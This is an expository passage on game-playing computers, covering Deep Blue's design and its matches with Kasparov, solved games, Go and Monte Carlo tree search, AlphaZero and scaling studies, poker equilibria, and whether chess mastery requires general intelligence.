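The team could adjust these values without making a new chip. Hsu says this meant he did not have to know how to play chess well, only whether a feature was important. For chess expertise, IBM hired the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin after the 1996 match to play against the machine and find its weaknesses. Miguel Illescas, Nick de Firmian and John Fedorowicz helped him. The grandmasters also built the machine's opening book, a store of prepared moves for the start of the game.

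### How far Deep Blue was brute force

Deep Blue can reasonably be called brute force. The team increased its chips from 216 to 480 between the two matches, and the machine reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies in three minutes. Hsu and his colleagues had also estimated the speed needed to match Kasparov, and a machine of about that speed beat him two years later. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu still described search speed as apparently necessary for success.

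On the same slides, he doubted that speed was enough. He wrote that Deep Thought was a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to study and exploit a machine's mistakes. He therefore ranked chip speed below the amount of knowledge the team could fit on the chip. Campbell and colleagues report that the team spent most of its time between the two matches on the evaluation function.

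Deep Blue's search was also quite selective. Without its 40-ply extensions, it could have searched every move about two plies deeper, to about 14 plies. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, two more plies take about 30 times as much work, so by this estimate the machine used roughly 97 per cent of its capacity on lines chosen for extra depth. Extensions are compatible with brute force as defined earlier, but the 1997 chip could also discard moves it classified as irrelevant in the last few plies before quiescence search. This is forward pruning, so the search was not quite full-width.

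It is harder to tell how much of Deep Blue's strength came from the number of positions it searched, but an accident in early 1997 provided some evidence. A hardware bug and a reduced clock speed left a single test chip running at 7 to 14 per cent of its normal rate, about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a personal computer. The slowed chip won all ten games the team played against two leading commercial programs. Hsu calculated with about 95 per cent confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger than those programs. The Elo formula gives a similar answer, since a player with a 200-point advantage has at most about a 6 per cent chance of winning ten games in a row.

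Since the speeds were about equal, the chip's advantage must have come from something else, such as better evaluation or a better choice of lines to extend. Hsu warned against reading too much into the result. The commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, and the chip exploited the same ones repeatedly.

Deep Blue Jr., a version of the machine that ran on a single workstation, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2,500s. Hsu put its strength above 2,700, enough for the world's top ten. One node of the full machine held 16 of the 480 chips, so a machine of that size would have kept most of the full machine's strength with a thirtieth of the hardware. However, it would still have been far faster than any commercial program, and the grandmasters were playing training games against a machine they were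 helping to improve.

Nobody ran the experiment that could have separated the effects of Deep Blue's speed and its chess knowledge. Deep Blue would have had to play at several speeds, both with its full evaluation function and with most of the knowledge removed, as Berliner's group had done on a smaller scale with Hitech and Lotech. The evidence suggests that Deep Blue needed both speed and knowledge. Its knowledge made it much stronger than other programs when it ran at their speed, but there is no sign that it could have beaten Kasparov at that speed.

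### The 1996 match

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia, from 10 to 17 February 1996. He lost game one, which was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at the normal tournament rate. *Beyond Deep Blue* (Newborn, 2011) describes how Kasparov brought his pieces close to the machine's king while Deep Blue took a pawn on the other side of the board. Most human players would have been afraid to take a pawn while under attack. Deep Blue had calculated that it could survive, stayed a move ahead of the attack and won on move 37. Kasparov had five minutes left to reach move 40, and the machine had about an hour.

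Kasparov won the second game slowly and drew the next two. In the fifth, he offered a draw after 23 moves. The rules let the Deep Blue team decide whether to accept, but they discussed it for so long that the computer played its next move, which amounted to refusing. Deep Blue then failed to make progress, moving its queen back and forth between two squares while Kasparov improved his position, and it lost.

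In the last game Kasparov kept the position closed, much as Levy had against Cray Blitz in 1984. He passed up a promising sacrifice because the attack would have opened the board and given the machine tactics to calculate. Deep Blue's pieces ended up shut in a corner, and it resigned on move 43. Kasparov won the match by 4 points to 2.

Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". Kasparov had learned during the match, while the machine had repeated its mistakes. For the rematch, the team made sure they could change the values of the evaluation features between games.

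### The 1997 match

The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, with prize money of $1.1 million.

| Game | White | Result | Score, Deep Blue–Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 0–1 |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 3½–2½ |

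The second game affected Kasparov most. Deep Blue gradually took control of the board, and he resigned after its 45th move. By the next morning his friends had found that he could have forced a draw by checking the white king repeatedly. Deep Blue had allowed the draw with a poor king move just before the end, so both players had missed it. In the next three games Kasparov seemed to have chances to win but didn't take them.

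In the final game, Kasparov chose an opening in which White can give up a knight for a lasting attack. Newborn thinks he expected Deep Blue to misplay the resulting position and lose. Deep Blue made the sacrifice, which was in its opening book, and then handled the complications better than he had expected. Kasparov resigned on move 19. Both grandmasters' preparation and search contributed to the win. Winning the match earned Hsu, Campbell and Hoane the last Fredkin Prize.

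### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, or 58.3 per cent. The Elo formula turns this into a difference in playing strength:

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58 points

Hsu estimated Deep Blue's performance rating at about 2,875, based on a rating of about 2,815 for Kasparov. He cautioned against taking this estimate too seriously because the sample was so small.

Deep Blue's two wins, three draws and one loss give its score a standard error of about 14 percentage points and a 95 per cent range of about 31 to 86 per cent. In rating terms, Deep Blue could have been anywhere from 140 points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. Even this range is approximate with so few games.

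If Deep Blue and Kasparov had been equally strong and drawn half their games, each would have had a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match, with a 23 per cent chance of a tie. Deep Blue's win was therefore quite likely even if it was no better than Kasparov. Confirming a 58-point rating advantage at the usual standard of statistical significance would take nearly 70 games with a similar share of draws.

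The same uncertainty affects any comparison between the two matches. Deep Blue's scores correspond to a rating 120 points below Kasparov's in 1996 and 58 points above it in 1997. This apparent improvement of almost 180 points is more than doubling the speed would be expected to produce, but six games per match give little evidence of how much the new evaluation function helped. Over both matches, Kasparov scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½. Newborn judges that they were essentially equal in 1997, which fits the results well.

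### Kasparov's complaints

Before the rematch, Kasparov complained that he had not seen the games Deep Blue had played since the Philadelphia match. The team answered that it had none to give him except practice games against the grandmasters it had hired. World champions normally prepare by studying an opponent's recent games, so this put Kasparov at a disadvantage, especially as Deep Blue's team could study decades of his. Newborn thinks it mattered less than Kasparov believed, since most of the program was unchanged.

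Kasparov's more serious complaint was that a person might have helped Deep Blue during the games. He was most suspicious of the second game. On moves 36 and 37, Deep Blue passed up chances to win pawns with its queen and instead improved its position, which cut off his counterattack. He did not believe a computer would do this. IBM denied cheating and said that people had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed. It later published the logs on its website.

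Search depth is a more ordinary explanation for the suspicious moves. If Deep Blue had gone after the pawns on move 36, the critical reply would have come at the sixth ply. A 12-ply search would have covered that reply and the six plies after it, so the machine could have detected the danger. Deep Blue also blundered later in a way that would have let Kasparov force a draw, which makes secret help from a grandmaster less likely. Newborn notes that nobody ever substantiated the accusation and that a 2003 documentary about it contained no new evidence.

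Kasparov demanded a third match and promised to tear the machine "to pieces". IBM held talks with him but retired Deep Blue later in 1997. The decision left open whether Kasparov or the machine was stronger. Deep Blue's reputation therefore rested on six games, while commercial programs went on to play thousands.

### The matches of 2002 to 2006

Later matches show when machines overtook the best human players, but they can't show how strong Deep Blue was because they used other programs.

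| Year | Program | Opponent | Score, program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3–3 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½–½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4–2 |

Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, prepared for his first match against Deep Fritz, in Bahrain, by using Fritz on a laptop to analyse the 1997 games. He was shocked to find that Fritz seemed to play better than Deep Blue. He won two of the first three games in Bahrain but lost the fifth and sixth. The three drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 showed that the best players and the best programs were still about level more than five years after Deep Blue's victory.

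In London in 2005, Hydra, which used special-purpose chess hardware, won five games and drew one against Adams, one of the world's top ten players. This was the first result too one-sided to put down to luck. By the same calculation as before, an equal opponent would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of doing so well. Adams was not the world champion, but the gap in strength between him and the champion was far smaller than the gap this score implies between him and Hydra.

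Deep Fritz's 4–2 victory over Kramnik in 2006 was less decisive than the score suggests. Four of the six games were drawn, and Kramnik lost one of the others by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. An equal opponent would score at least 4 out of 6 about 19 per cent of the time. But coming after Hydra's result, the match left little doubt that programs were ahead, and it was the last major match on even terms. Newborn had set out to write a book about the matches between people and programs after 1997, but by the time he finished it in 2010, he had made the programs its main subject, because the only open question was which program was best.

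## Why the method stayed inside games

By 2006, programs that relied on deep search had beaten two world chess champions. The same method worked even better in checkers and Othello, but it failed in Go and poker and was almost useless in ordinary office work. Deep search suits chess because the game meets six conditions.

| Condition | What the search uses it for |
|---|---|
| Known, fixed rules | Listing every legal move and no others |
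| Full information | Knowing exactly which position it is in |
| A cheap, exact simulator | Trying out millions of moves a second without error |
| A clear goal | Scoring a finished game |
| A manageable branching factor | Looking many plies ahead |
| A quick evaluation that tracks who is winning | Scoring the positions where it stops early |

Minimax also assumes that there are two players and that whatever helps one hurts the other.

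### Checkers and Othello

Checkers, or English draughts, suits search better than chess does. Players must capture when they can, so many positions have only one legal move, and the captures quickly reduce the number of pieces. In 1994 Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, searched at least 19 plies ahead in its match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, so the match didn't settle which of them was better. Chinook's developers later solved the game.

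Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, distinguish three levels of solution:

- An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play, but not how to achieve it.
- A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position.
- A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

Hex has an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that same strategy and win too, which is impossible. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but the argument does not identify a single good move.

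Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A backward search labelled every position with one piece as a win, loss or draw, then every position with two pieces, and so on up to ten, producing a database of 39 trillion positions. A forward search then ran from the start of the game until its lines reached the database. It used Chinook's evaluation function to choose what to try to prove next, but only proven results counted. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 of the game's approximately 5 × 10^20 positions. Alpha-beta and the database made it unnecessary to examine most of the rest.

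Othello is a larger game, with about 10^28 positions. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over enemy discs trapped in a line between two of their own. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a weak solution, in which perfect play also ends in a draw. He listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise when 50 squares are empty, treating mirror images as the same, and chose 2,587 whose values would together prove the result. Proving those values required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Edax, a strong Othello program that uses alpha-beta, solved them by examining 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years, so he used his employer's supercomputers.

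Neither solution guarantees the best possible result against a player who makes mistakes. Takizawa's software never loses, but it may fail to exploit a blunder, and he describes his result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution because some positions still take a lot of computing to play correctly. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) aims for software that also takes full advantage of an opponent's errors, and achieves this for Othello on a 6×6 board.

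The Othello proof was checked less thoroughly than the checkers proof, parts of which other people had verified independently. *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on a computational complexity blog, warned that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified Takizawa's work. Edax's author, Richard Delorme, reports in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* that he looked at Takizawa's changes to the program and approved them. His approval is useful evidence about the code, but it does not confirm the 1.5 billion results.

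Othello also shows how much a good evaluation function matters. Counting discs is misleading in the middle of the game, because a few moves can turn most of them over. Michael Buro's program Logistello instead scored patterns of discs along edges, corners and diagonals, with weights fitted to 11 million positions. Searching only three plies, it was about as strong as Bill, a leading 1980s program that searched eight or nine. At full strength, it beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997.

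### Why Go resisted search

Go meets four of the conditions. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, a computer can simulate moves with little computation, and the players count the score at the end. But a full-size board has 361 points, and a player has about 250 legal moves per turn on average.

That branching factor only partly explains why Go programs were so weak. Ideal alpha-beta pruning reduces it to its square root, which is about 16 in Go and 5.9 in chess. A machine that examined 200 million positions a second for three minutes could then search about nine plies in Go and nearly 14 in chess. Belle played chess at master level with a search of about eight plies.

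The larger problem was evaluating positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate of who is winning. In Go, all stones are alike, and players may capture few of them. Who is winning depends on which groups of stones will survive and how much territory they will surround, and fights that end a hundred moves later can decide both. Nobody could write a formula that was both quick and reliable. Around 2001 the best programs played only at the level of middling amateurs, and specialists expected them to take many decades to match the world champion.

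On very small Go boards, a program can search to the end of the game and needs no estimate. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) proved the value of the 5×5 board in 16 minutes on six processor threads. The largest boards it solved have 30 points, less than a tenth as many as a full board.

Their results also show how much a search depends on the exact rules. "Superko" forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, while a simpler rule forbids only an immediate recapture. On a 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under one earlier version of the simpler rule, but only by 12 under superko. Superko also makes the search harder, because whether a move is legal depends on the whole history of the game. Two identical boards can have different values, so a program cannot safely reuse results from an ordinary transposition table. An earlier solver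 took 3.3 seconds to solve the 4×4 board with the simpler rule and 1.1 hours with a form of superko.

### Random games and learned evaluation

Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in Go in 2006, avoids the need for an evaluation formula. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. It follows the tree it has built so far, choosing a move at each position.
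2. It adds a new position at the end of that line.
3. It plays the game to the end from there with random or nearly random moves.
4. It records the result at every position along the line.

The program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule chooses the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those games it won, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Suppose that after 100 games move A has won 30 out of 60, B has won 12 out of 30, and C has won 3 out of 10. With c = 1, the values are about 0.78, 0.79 and 0.98. The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C keeps losing, its value falls and the program returns to the others. In the end, the program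 plays the move it has tried most often.

Averaging the results of many random games played from a position gives some information about that position, though each result alone is a poor guide. Finished Go games are also easy to score. Go programs that used this method soon reached the level of strong amateurs. Like alpha-beta search, the method needs fixed rules, a simulator and a clear result.

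DeepMind's AlphaGo then added neural networks, which are programs with large numbers of adjustable values that training sets automatically. One network suggested promising moves, which reduced the effective branching factor. Another estimated who was winning, which provided the quick evaluation that Go had lacked. In effect, AlphaGo was Shannon's Type B program with a selection rule learned through training instead of written by hand. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

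AlphaZero, the successor DeepMind published in 2017, began with only the rules and random play, and learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its search replaces the random game in step 3 with the network's estimate of the result. The network also rates each move, which affects how soon the program tries it.

AlphaZero's better evaluation of positions let it search far fewer of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives its speed as 80,000 positions a second in chess, 40,000 in shogi and 16,000 in Go. Stockfish, then a conventional alpha-beta program, searched 70 million a second in chess. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* describes later tests in which AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. DeepMind's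 chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision.

chess24 reports that AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish and lost 6. The match lasted 1,000 games, so the rest were draws, and the Elo formula makes AlphaZero about 52 points stronger. That is close to the 58 points suggested by Deep Blue's score against Kasparov, but it rests on far more games. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time, which means it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. It lost only when its share fell to a thirtieth.

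These ratios overstate how much computing AlphaZero saved. It did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish and ran on chips designed for neural networks. It also did much of its computing beforehand, in training, which *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts at about 44 million games for chess.

A neural network can also work with alpha-beta, as it does in later versions of Stockfish.

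### Training in place of search

A learned player can use more computing power by training longer before a game or by searching more during it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the effects of both. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and compared the best of them with a program that plays perfectly on those boards.

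Over most of the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 rating points, so a player with twice its opponent's computation wins roughly two games in three. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws two numbers against an opponent's one wins two times in three. He suggests that the size of a Hex player's pool of strategies may likewise be proportional to its computation, though he admits the match could be a coincidence.

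Programs that learned to play still faced the exponential growth that makes large games hard to search. The computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. On the 9×9 board, the fastest training run came close to perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 (7⁴) times as much computation, or around 300 days on the same card.

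Jones also found that a player with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position per move. He had expected search to need less computing than training for the same improvement. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

The gain from training varies between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board each turn. For a player with training computation C against an opponent with C′, they found

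expected score = 1 / (1 + (C′/C)^0.55)

in both games. This amounts to 220 rating points for a tenfold increase, less than half of Jones's figure for Hex, and they could not say why the two differed. The agreement between Connect Four and Pentago is striking because a Connect Four position has at most 7 moves and a Pentago position has up to 288.

Larger networks do not always play better, even at the game they trained on. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that in checkers and Oware, an African seed-sowing game, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. These games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in the training data. The larger networks became more accurate on those positions but less accurate on early ones, where the game is usually decided.

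A DeepMind group led by Anian Ruoss went furthest in replacing search with training. In 2024 they trained a network on positions that Stockfish had scored, taken from ten million human games. The network rates each legal move and plays the best one, without looking at any replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, though Lichess ratings are not directly comparable with official ones. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish had found the scores by searching. Neumann and Gros point to the group's finding that the choice of training positions had a strong effect. The network solved more chess puzzles when all positions were equally likely to appear in training than when common ones appeared more often.

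MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, could search without using the exact rules of the game. AlphaZero had used those rules to work out the position after each move in its search, whereas MuZero learned to predict what would follow. It matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games, for which nobody had written out the rules. It still needed a real game to practise on, with a score and unlimited restarts.

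### Poker and hidden information

In poker, a player cannot see the opponent's cards and so does not know which position the game is in. A program that searched every possible deal as if all the cards were visible, then averaged the results, would miss bluffing, an essential part of the game, because a player who can see all the cards has no reason to bluff.

A small invented game shows the difficulty. There are $2 in the pot. Anna holds an ace or a queen, with equal probability, and Ben holds a king. Anna can bet $2 or check. If she checks, the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold and give her the pot, or he can call by putting in $2 of his own. If he calls, the higher card wins everything.

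Anna should always bet with the ace. If she never bets with the queen, Ben can safely fold whenever she bets, but if she always does, he can profitably call. Ben risks $2 to win $4, so calling and folding are equally good for him when exactly one bet in three is a bluff, which happens when Anna bets with half of her queens. By similar reasoning, Ben should call half the time.

Neither player can then do better by changing only their own strategy, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The best way to play the queen is to randomize, with a probability that depends on how Anna plays the ace in a different branch of the tree. Minimax picks a single best move in each position using only the positions that can follow from it, so it cannot find this strategy.

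Poker programs therefore store values for sets of situations that a player cannot tell apart, instead of for individual positions. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), a study of a number puzzle, describes this difference and gives the aim in games with hidden information as a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium.

The usual method is counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself and, after each round, calculates how much better each alternative would have done. It adds up these amounts, called regrets, and makes choices with large positive totals more often. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, its average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

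In 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, Libratus and DeepStack used this idea to beat professionals at two-player Texas hold'em without betting limits. Both also searched during play, using values that took the hidden cards into account. Faster alpha-beta search could not have produced these wins.

### Drafting a policy on sick leave

In 1957, Simon and Newell used writing a sick-leave policy as an example of an ill-structured problem. Nobody can list the legal moves, because a draft can contain any sentence. If the writer chooses each of 500 words from a vocabulary of 2,000, there are about 10^1650 possible texts, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10^120 lines of play in chess. Most of these texts are nonsense, but only someone who understands the subject can tell which.

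The writer also doesn't know how often employees will fall ill or how managers will apply the rules. Minimax would give the wrong advice even if a program could apply it, because it assumes an opponent, and the staff are not trying to make the policy fail.

The lack of a simulator is harder to overcome. A chess program can try a move and take it back in less than a millionth of a second. A company that adopts a policy has to wait months to see the effects, and it can't go back to the same starting point to try another. AlphaZero learned its evaluation from the results of millions of games, far more results than a company could get by changing its policies.

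Even then, it would be unclear what counts as success. A policy may cut costs but bring sick people to work, and managers, employees and courts may disagree about which matters more. The company could choose a number to maximize, such as days worked, but a search would then select policies that raised that number, whether or not they were any good. Language models now draft such documents, but they learn this from large amounts of text, not by searching a game tree.

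### A general method and a general system

Alpha-beta is a general method, at least within games. It needs only a list of legal moves, a way to make and retract them, and a way to score positions. Belle, Chinook, Logistello and Edax all used it, and it can solve Connect Four. But each program was narrow, because its makers had written the moves and the evaluation for one game. Deep Blue is the extreme case. Its chips had the moves of the chess pieces wired in, so it could not have played checkers, a much easier game for a computer.

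General game-playing programs fall between single-game programs and general systems. They receive the rules, written in a formal language, only when the contest begins, and have a few minutes to prepare. Their programmers do not know what the game will be, so they cannot supply an evaluation function for it. Stanford University researchers started an annual competition for such programs in 2005. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 using Monte Carlo tree search, which suits the task because it can start from the rules alone.

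These programs can play a game that is new to them, which Deep Blue could not do, but they play it much worse than a program built for that game. They were still comparatively weak in 2018, when DeepMind published its full account of AlphaZero. They also need someone to state the rules exactly, including the legal moves and winning conditions, so they are general only across tasks that already meet most of the conditions for search.

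AlphaZero is more general than Deep Blue because the same learning method works for several games. Each game still needs its own training, and the network trained for chess does not play Go. DeepMind reports that training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

Athénan, from Paris Dauphine University, applies one learning method to an even wider range of games, combining a learned evaluation with a form of minimax. *The 2025 Computer Olympiad* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) reports that it entered eleven events and won nine, including international draughts, Hex and backgammon, which involves dice. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave wrote Athénan and also organized the Olympiad, and eight of the nine wins came in events with only one other entrant. The results are good evidence that the method works in many games but weaker evidence of how strongly it plays them. The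 pair entered separate Hex programs for the 11×11 and 13×13 boards.

### What carried over from Deep Blue

IBM has said that Deep Blue's architecture was later used in financial modelling, data mining and molecular dynamics, the simulation of how molecules move. Such work can benefit from many processors running in parallel, and the engineers had learned how to keep 480 chess chips busy at once. But none of the three is a game between two opponents, and none can use a chess evaluation function or chips that generate chess moves. The rest of the machine was a general-purpose computer that IBM was already selling for business and scientific calculations. IBM's claim is therefore believable for the computer and the engineering experience, but it isn't evidence that the chess-playing part of Deep Blue had other uses.

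Search techniques from games research have spread further beyond games than the game-playing machines have. Schaeffer and colleagues say that researchers have applied them successfully to optimization, planning and bioinformatics. In 2019 Akihiro Kishimoto, who had worked on the checkers proof, and colleagues at IBM adapted a method from the proof's forward search to plan how to make chemicals. The method looks first at the positions that seem easiest to prove. This task has the same structure as proving a win. A player needs only one good move but an answer to every reply, and a chemist needs only one suitable reaction at each step but must obtain every ingredient for it. Kishimoto's team could reuse the search procedure, but they had to replace the rules of checkers with a model of chemical reactions.

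## Does playing chess well require general intelligence?

Long before Deep Blue, many people assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), predicting that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought any program that could would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. It might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry (quoted in Ernest Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

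The argument has three steps:

1. People need general powers of thought to play chess well.
2. A task that needs those powers in people also needs them in a machine.
3. A machine that plays like a champion therefore has them.

During the 1997 match, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter rejected almost the same argument in *How Hard Is Chess*. He agreed that people have to think to play chess, but argued that they also have to think to do arithmetic and don't conclude from this that a calculator has a mind.

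### What chess masters remember

Adriaan de Groot, whose recordings of masters thinking aloud Shannon had used, studied what makes masters better than weaker players. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) summarizes his findings. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or slightly fewer, and de Groot found no large difference in how far they looked ahead. But masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players spent much of theirs working out the consequences of bad ones.

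De Groot did find a large difference in memory. After looking at a position for five seconds, grandmasters and masters could put about 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares. Players below master level did much worse.

Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a good amateur (class A on the American scale) and a beginner. The master was apparently Hans Berliner, since they thank him for his "masterful performance as a subject". They used positions from published games and made others by placing the same pieces on random squares. The master found some of the game positions confusing because they came from the middle of an exchange, so Chase and Simon added nine quieter positions from a puzzle book. The table gives the results after one five-second look.

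| Player | Middlegame, 24 to 26 pieces | Endgame, 12 to 15 pieces | Puzzle positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 correct | 8 correct | 81% correct |
| Class A player | 8 correct | 7 correct | 49% correct |
| Beginner | 4 correct | 4 correct | 33% correct |

With the random positions, the master's advantage disappeared. All three players remembered fewer pieces than the beginner had remembered from real games.

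Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember chess positions well because they see familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remember each group as one item, not because their memories are unusually good in general. A person who can hold about five items in mind can then remember 20 to 25 pieces if each chunk contains four or five. Similarly, someone who reads English can remember a short sentence after a glance, but not the same letters in random order. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

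The experiment had only three subjects, but its results agree with de Groot's. Later researchers found that strong players remember random positions slightly better than weak players do, although the difference is much smaller than with real positions.

It is less clear how much these patterns explain about how players choose a move. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that the theory neglected search, and proposed one in which looking ahead mattered more. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* counters that Holding's theory lacks mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. In both theories, much of a master's skill depends on chess knowledge that does not help with a random board, let alone a different task.

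### Are better chess players more intelligent?

If chess skill depended mainly on general intelligence, more intelligent people should play much better. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. A correlation of that size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in chess skill.

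If Elo ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points and IQ scores have one of 15, a correlation of 0.24 would make a player with an IQ 15 points higher than another's 48 rating points stronger on average. The stronger player would score about 57 per cent against the other under the Elo formula.

The link between intelligence and chess skill was weaker among experienced players. For reasoning, the correlation was 0.32 among unrated players and 0.14 among rated ones, and 0.32 among young people and 0.11 among adults. Burgoyne and colleagues advise caution because these comparisons overlap. All the adults had ratings, while most of the young people did not, and the studies usually measured unrated players' skill with a chess test instead of games. Full IQ tests gave a correlation of only 0.10, which could be due to chance. But there were only six such results, and one, from a group of elite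 young players, was strongly negative. Without it, the average rose to 0.24.

These figures probably understate how much intelligence matters. In the five studies that reported IQ, the average was 120.5, well above the population average of 100. If few people with low scores take up chess seriously, a comparison among players will miss part of the effect. Height may likewise be a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players, although being tall helps a person become one. The rated players also varied less in strength than chess players generally, which tends to reduce any correlation.

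Everyone in these studies had ordinary human intelligence, so they could understand the rules, follow a teacher and work out why a plan had failed. Comparing these players cannot show whether someone without these abilities could learn chess.

Another test is whether learning chess improves other abilities. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. On average, the lessons raised scores in mathematics, reading and general cognitive tests by about a third of a standard deviation. But few of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children may have improved because of the novelty or the extra attention. In a 2017 review, Sala and Gobet concluded that the benefits tended to vanish in better-designed experiments. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, pupils who had taken chess lessons were no better at mathematics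 a year later than pupils who had not.

The assumption about people is therefore true in a weak sense. People use general powers of thought to learn chess, but masters differ from amateurs mostly in their knowledge of chess. If so, even a human champion's skill is weak evidence of exceptional ability at anything else.

### A champion that did not know what checkmate was

Davis wrote his review after Kasparov won the 1996 match, but he already considered Hofstadter's forecast "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it could only produce the next move and could not answer elementary questions about chess. Davis's examples include whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one (it won't, because bishops move diagonally) and what checkmate is.

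Deep Blue's victory a year later completed the counterexample. People who knew only its moves could still make Hofstadter's inference. In his Time article *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov describes a pawn that Deep Blue let him capture in the first game of the 1996 match. It struck him as "a wonderful and extremely human move", because a person would have judged that the open position was worth a pawn. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back.

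The people who built Deep Blue had general intelligence, but if theirs is enough, a champion machine need not have any of its own. Gelernter may well be right that Deep Blue is evidence that human beings are "champion machine builders", but this doesn't show that a machine needs general intelligence to play chess well.

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine for typed conversations of limited length, perhaps an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as its programmers', but Block argued that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

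Shannon's imaginary dictionary, with the right move for every chess position, is the chess version of Block's machine. It would play perfectly without any search, but nobody could use it for anything else. Neither machine could exist in practice, but Block only needed his to be logically possible, because he was arguing against the view that intelligent behaviour is all there is to intelligence. A real computer cannot store the right move for every chess position, so it must work some moves out. Deep Blue did this by search, which answers the objection that perhaps only general intelligence could do it.

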